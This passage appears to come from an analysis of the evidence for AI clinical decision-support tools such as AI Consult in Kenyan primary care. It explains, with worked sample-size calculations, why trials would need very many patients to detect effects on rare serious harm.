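MEDIC is the only one of these systems built around a curated source and checked rules, and the evidence for it covers only near misses. AI Consult has evidence from patients, but it is a model that reviews a clinician's work, with a guideline summary in its instructions. With a product such as OpenEvidence, the doctor asks and the model answers, so the Kenyan results are weak evidence of whether such products help patients. Neither MEDIC nor AI Consult was compared with a version that lacked its grounding, so the effect of grounding on patients has not been measured for either.

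In 2019 and 2020, Penda built hand-written decision trees for common conditions into its records software. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year. That is a far larger change than any AI Consult achieved, but Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time and had no comparison group. The decision trees also covered few conditions, which is why Penda turned to a language model.

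Medication checks have produced some encouraging results in detecting errors, though this is still some way from showing that they prevent injuries. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, studied a model as an aid to safe prescribing in 16 specialties. According to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, model screening combined with physician review detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

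Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026. Tao and colleagues tested a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care, and Li and colleagues tested a primary care chatbot that its developers had designed with the community. Both chatbots, like AI Consult, differ from a reference tool that answers doctors' questions from a curated source. Physicians' results on written cases can't show whether such a tool reduces harm to patients, because no patient's health depends on the answers.

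### How many patients a trial would need

Serious injuries are rare in primary care, which makes them very hard to study. Suppose that errors seriously injure one patient in 1,000 and that a new check halves this. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the injury rates without and with the check. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_2 = 0.0005$, each group needs about 47,000 patients.

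That assumes patients' outcomes are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5, and expected to lose 10% of patients before the end. With the same allowances, the trial would need about 157,000 patients in total. The table shows how this number changes under other assumptions.

| Rate without the check | Rate with the check | Patients needed in total |
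|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 157,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.075% | 732,000 |

The first row uses the failure rates that Agweyu and colleagues planned for, though they set a somewhat higher target of 9,000. The second row uses rates close to those they observed for death or hospital admission, which were 0.4% without the tool (17 patients) and 0.3% with it (14 patients). That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

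The same calculation can be applied to the fall in treatment errors in the first Kenyan study, from 57% to 49% of visits. If 1% of those errors cause harm, as estimated for medication errors, harm would fall from about 5.7 to 4.9 patients per 1,000. Detecting that would take roughly half a million patients. The 1% comes from a different setting and could be quite wrong here, but the example shows that a real improvement in care could easily go undetected in a trial of 9,700.

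Recruiting enough clinicians may be harder than recruiting enough patients. Penda records about 400,000 visits a year, so it could reach 157,000 patients within months. But the multiplier of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per clinician, so the trial would need more than 1,700 clinicians, and Penda has just over 100. Adding many more patients per clinician would provide much less information than adding clinicians, because the same clinician's habits affect all of that clinician's patients. Simulations by two outside academics likewise indicated that detecting modest changes in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend the trial.

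The trial was also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Reviewers linked none of the serious events to AI Consult, but when an event doesn't occur in $n$ patients, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For the 4,693 patients treated with the tool, that is about one in 1,560. At that rate, AI Consult could be seriously harming as many as 250 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 yearly visits.
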